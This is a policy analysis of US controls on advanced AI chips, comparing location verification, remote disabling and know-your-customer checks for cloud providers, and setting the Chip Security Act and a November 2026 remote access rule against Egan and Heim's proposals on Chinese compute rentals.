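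Security is a much stronger argument against disabling chips than against checking their location. An attacker with a stolen location key can fake the location of one chip. If an attacker gained control of the licensing system, or the system failed, many lawful customers could lose the use of their chips at once. The December 2024 CNAS paper itself cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to private data, as an example of what to avoid.

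Aarne, Fist and Withers reply that their design needs no secret monitoring or back doors, and offline licensing would make the limits predictable for the owner. This addresses the secrecy objection, but customers would still depend on whoever issues the licenses. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, would need continuing permission from an American company or agency to run chips it had paid for.

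Relying on one security module also gives attackers a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorisation. This design might be harder to defeat, but it would apply only to future chips.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risk from alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions and claims that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The dispute matters most for lawful sales, because a Chinese company worried about American control can buy from Huawei instead.

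Opponents also have some reason to fear that location checks will lead to chips being disabled. Brass and Aarne suggested that regulators could eventually lock or slow chips that failed a check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act, the main bill on location checks, "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This would prevent BIS from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from installing one or Congress from requiring one later.

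### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would require location verification on covered chips within 180 days, and licence holders would have to report diversion, tampering or a chip in the wrong place. The bill also provides for stronger "secondary" protections later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Legis1.

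Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that a Senate amendment would include the bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In mid-November the Senate was still considering whether to add the chip measures.

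The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. The basic method evidently works, but a demonstration doesn't show how often it would fail across a worldwide stock of chips.

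IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Two days later, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

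The requirement could expose a cloud company that diverts its chips, as investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing. It would not reach the small resellers that Grunewald and Fist thought most important in 2024. Nvidia could also relax its requirement at any time, whereas the Act would bind every exporter of covered chips.

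## Identity checks on cloud customers, and whether Chinese firms should be able to rent chips

A Chinese company may still be renting a chip that passes every location check. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their largest AI customers, as banks identify account holders, and to report the risky ones to the government. Lennart Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

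Microsoft had already called for such a scheme, and Fist, Heim and Jordan Schneider had done the same in a June 2023 commentary, "Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls".

### Which customers the scheme would cover

The checks would apply to any customer whose total computing use passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models at the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so companies working at this scale could afford to comply.

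Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its data:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would reach that total in about 23 days. Egan and Heim suggest alerts at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were set at that total, the 80 percent alert would leave less than five days to finish the checks. But customers normally have to negotiate orders this large in advance, so the provider would usually know much earlier.

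A customer's total compute also includes experiments and failed runs, which can bring it to two to four times the compute of the final training run. A threshold at GPT-4's level could therefore apply to developers whose final run used only a quarter to half that amount.

The government would need to review the threshold regularly. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. On that trend, a threshold meant to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 would have had to fall by a factor of about 27 between October 2023 and December 2026. A threshold meant to catch only the leading developers would have had to rise, so the government would have to decide which group it wanted to catch.

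### What providers would have to do

Above the threshold, a provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25 percent. It would check their details against government registries, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also keep records and watch for changes in use.

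The provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from that country, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need.

Providers could generally still serve the customers they reported. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider gave above-threshold compute to a company on the Entity List, but they explicitly did not propose extending that restriction to other Chinese companies. They wanted the government to first learn how Chinese firms used US compute, then add limits where it found a risk.

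A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules. The history of banking suggests it would also need to impose fines. Many US banks neglected their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Enforcement is expensive. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to the Treasury agency that polices financial crime, more than BIS's entire 2025 budget of $191 million. A compute scheme would cover far fewer customers and should cost much less, but its staff would need enough technical knowledge to tell when a provider was not complying.

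### The rule proposed in January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who was opening accounts, as a defence against cyberattacks. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two ideas, with light checks on all accounts and thorough ones on the largest AI customers.

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule apparently never took effect. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, notes that providers still had no binding duty to verify customers or share their information with the government.

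The article gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A university account would probably fall far below a threshold set at GPT-4's level, so only the lighter checks on all accounts would likely have caught it.

### Three answers on renting

In July 2023 Representative Jeff Jackson introduced a bill to stop anyone in China or Macau from using controlled chips through the cloud. In posts that year by CNAS and Georgetown's CSET, Fist and co-writers advised against blocking all Chinese cloud customers and explored targeted limits. Egan and Heim also opposed a blanket ban, because US providers could lose market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

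They also thought cloud access was easier to control than a chip sale. A few chips pose little risk on their own, but once they are in China, a buyer can combine them with others in a large cluster that the seller cannot see or switch off. A cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can limit or withdraw it.

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. Egan and Heim responded by taking their earlier reasoning further in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which argued that the United States should supply the computing power remotely instead. American companies would earn money both when Nvidia sold chips to a US cloud provider and when the provider rented them out. Washington could also negotiate at each rental renewal, whereas buyers replace chips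 only every three to four years.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop* takes a harder line. It supports KYC checks and the Remote Access Security Act, and argues that the United States should "close the door to China's access to American compute". Its author, a visiting fellow at CNAS, is probably Michelle Nie, because the CNAS staff profile *Michelle Nie* gives her the same position and lists compute governance among her subjects.

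All three positions are compatible with identity checks, and they partly answer different questions. The 2025 article compares renting chips with selling them, and someone could prefer renting to selling but think it best to do neither. But Egan and Heim recommend renting, which conflicts with barring Chinese firms from renting chips.

A limit on how much compute Chinese firms can rent could narrow the disagreement, though it would be hard to decide where to set it. In her July 2025 report, Egan wanted to deny China compute that could confer "meaningful military or strategic advantages", which leaves room for smaller rentals.

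### How much compute Chinese firms rent

The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that remote access could raise China's supply of AI compute by at least 60 percent in 2026, based on reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If that is a 60 percent increase, China would otherwise have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and rented chips would make up about 38 percent of the total.

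The "at least" assumes that the reports give a minimum. The figure also does not show how much compute China would lose under a ban, because some renters would buy H200s or Huawei chips instead. It is still a large amount. The H200 policy would let Chinese buyers obtain just under a million chips at most, and an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the rentals would equal roughly two-thirds of that maximum. They would also be nearly five times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, although that estimate covers a different year and a mixture of chips.

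Identity checks alone would not reduce this total. Tencent's 15,000-chip deal was lawful, so a provider that knew who Tencent was could still have signed it. The government would also have to prohibit or limit such rentals.

### Whether withdrawing access would work

A provider can cut off a customer at once, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. In the example of 10,000 H100s, a customer cut off after 23 days would already have done as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. Cutting off access is more useful against a company that serves a finished model to millions of users, because the company would immediately need other chips. However, the 2023 scheme was designed mainly for training and left the compute used to run models for later work.

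Egan and Heim could reply that large orders come with advance notice, so the government could refuse one before training began. This is a good reply if officials have already decided which customers and quantities to refuse, because the training may be over if they wait for evidence of harm.

Bargaining at each renewal works only if the customer cannot rent elsewhere. Chinese firms have rented chips in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia, so a demand from one American provider might send them to another country. Renting abroad also weakens the argument about revenue. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider about $80,000 per chip. Nvidia still earns money from such deals, but the rental revenue goes abroad. And when chips are scarce, an American provider that turned away a Chinese customer could probably rent the same chips to someone else.

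The case for renting is therefore stronger as a reason not to sell China the same chips than as a reason to supply China at all. Renting at least gives the government repeated chances to refuse access, whereas a buyer can keep training models on a chip for years.

### What identity checks would miss

KYC checks establish who a customer is, but not necessarily what it is doing. Training a model and running one can both take huge amounts of compute, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data even from the provider. Egan and Heim would instead look at the number of chip-hours and how the chips are connected, since these tend to differ between training and other work. A provider might be able to tell from this that a customer was training a large model, but not whether the model was for commercial or military use.

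Egan now wants the United States to promote confidential computing, because foreign customers worry about American surveillance. Confidential computing is compatible with the 2023 scheme, which never required providers to read customers' data, but it makes closer inspection harder. Egan and Heim hope that customers will eventually be able to prove how they used their compute without revealing their data.

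An AI developer could also split a project over several accounts or providers, much as people broke up transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit at American banks. Training a large model this way is awkward, because the chips need fast connections to one another. Providers could compare customer lists to find shared names without revealing the rest of either list, but they would first need assurance that doing so did not break US antitrust law.

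Shell companies are probably a bigger problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested government spot checks, which would be practical as long as few customers needed this much compute.

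A scheme that relies on cloud providers to report their customers would be of little use if a provider wanted to hide them, especially a provider based outside the United States, as Megaspeed is.

### Conditions for data centers abroad

Egan and Heim recognised that a scheme limited to US providers could drive customers to countries with looser rules. They wanted allies to adopt similar checks, coordinated by an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. As a last resort, the United States could refuse to send chips to countries and companies that did not cooperate.

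Egan set out more specific conditions in July 2025, after the Trump administration announced a deal that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to US companies building data centers there. She called for strong physical and cyber security, "robust know-your-customer requirements" to prevent unauthorized use through the cloud, and measures to stop anyone from diverting the chips to China. She suggested building on the security requirements of the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, under which companies also had to prevent Chinese actors from training leading models through the cloud.

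G42 shows why ownership checks can be difficult. It agreed to give up its Chinese investments before receiving US chips in 2024, but the investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

Egan would also limit how much compute most partners receive. The largest clusters would stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other countries would get enough compute for less demanding work. Critics say such conditions could push Gulf states towards Chinese suppliers. She replies that China cannot yet meet its own demand for AI compute, but says Washington should reconsider if that changes.

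BIS could now write these conditions into export licences for the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### How the November 2026 rule compares

CNAS published Michelle Nie Duncan's analysis of the rule, "Unpacking the Remote Access Rule," that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to regulate remote access more like physical shipments. Egan and Heim started from the opposite idea, that the government can treat renting more leniently than shipments because renting is easier to limit and reverse.

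| | Egan and Heim's scheme | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any customer above the threshold | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| What the threshold measures | One customer's total computing over time | Combined power of the chips serving all such companies in a data center |
| Main consequence | Identity checks, with a licence required only for Entity List companies | A licence required to supply the data center with chips |
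| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Probably not covered |

The two thresholds can give very different results. The rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size would need about ten months at full speed to match GPT-4's training. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit for years without triggering the rule, but would eventually reach Egan and Heim's threshold. If it rented 10,000 H100s for a week, it would have 13 times the computing power the rule allows but would use less than a third of the compute that went into GPT-4.

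The rule is much stricter towards ordinary Chinese companies than Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, which would have let them rent chips on a large scale after passing the checks. It also uses the leverage that Egan and Heim had kept as a last resort, since a foreign data center that ignores the rule may lose its supply of American chips. But it does not show the US government which American or European companies are training the most powerful models, which was one of the main purposes of the 2023 scheme.

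The Remote Access Security Act could close the domestic gap, but the Senate version covers only customers who rent computing infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and code. It recommends that the Senate add these platforms to the bill.
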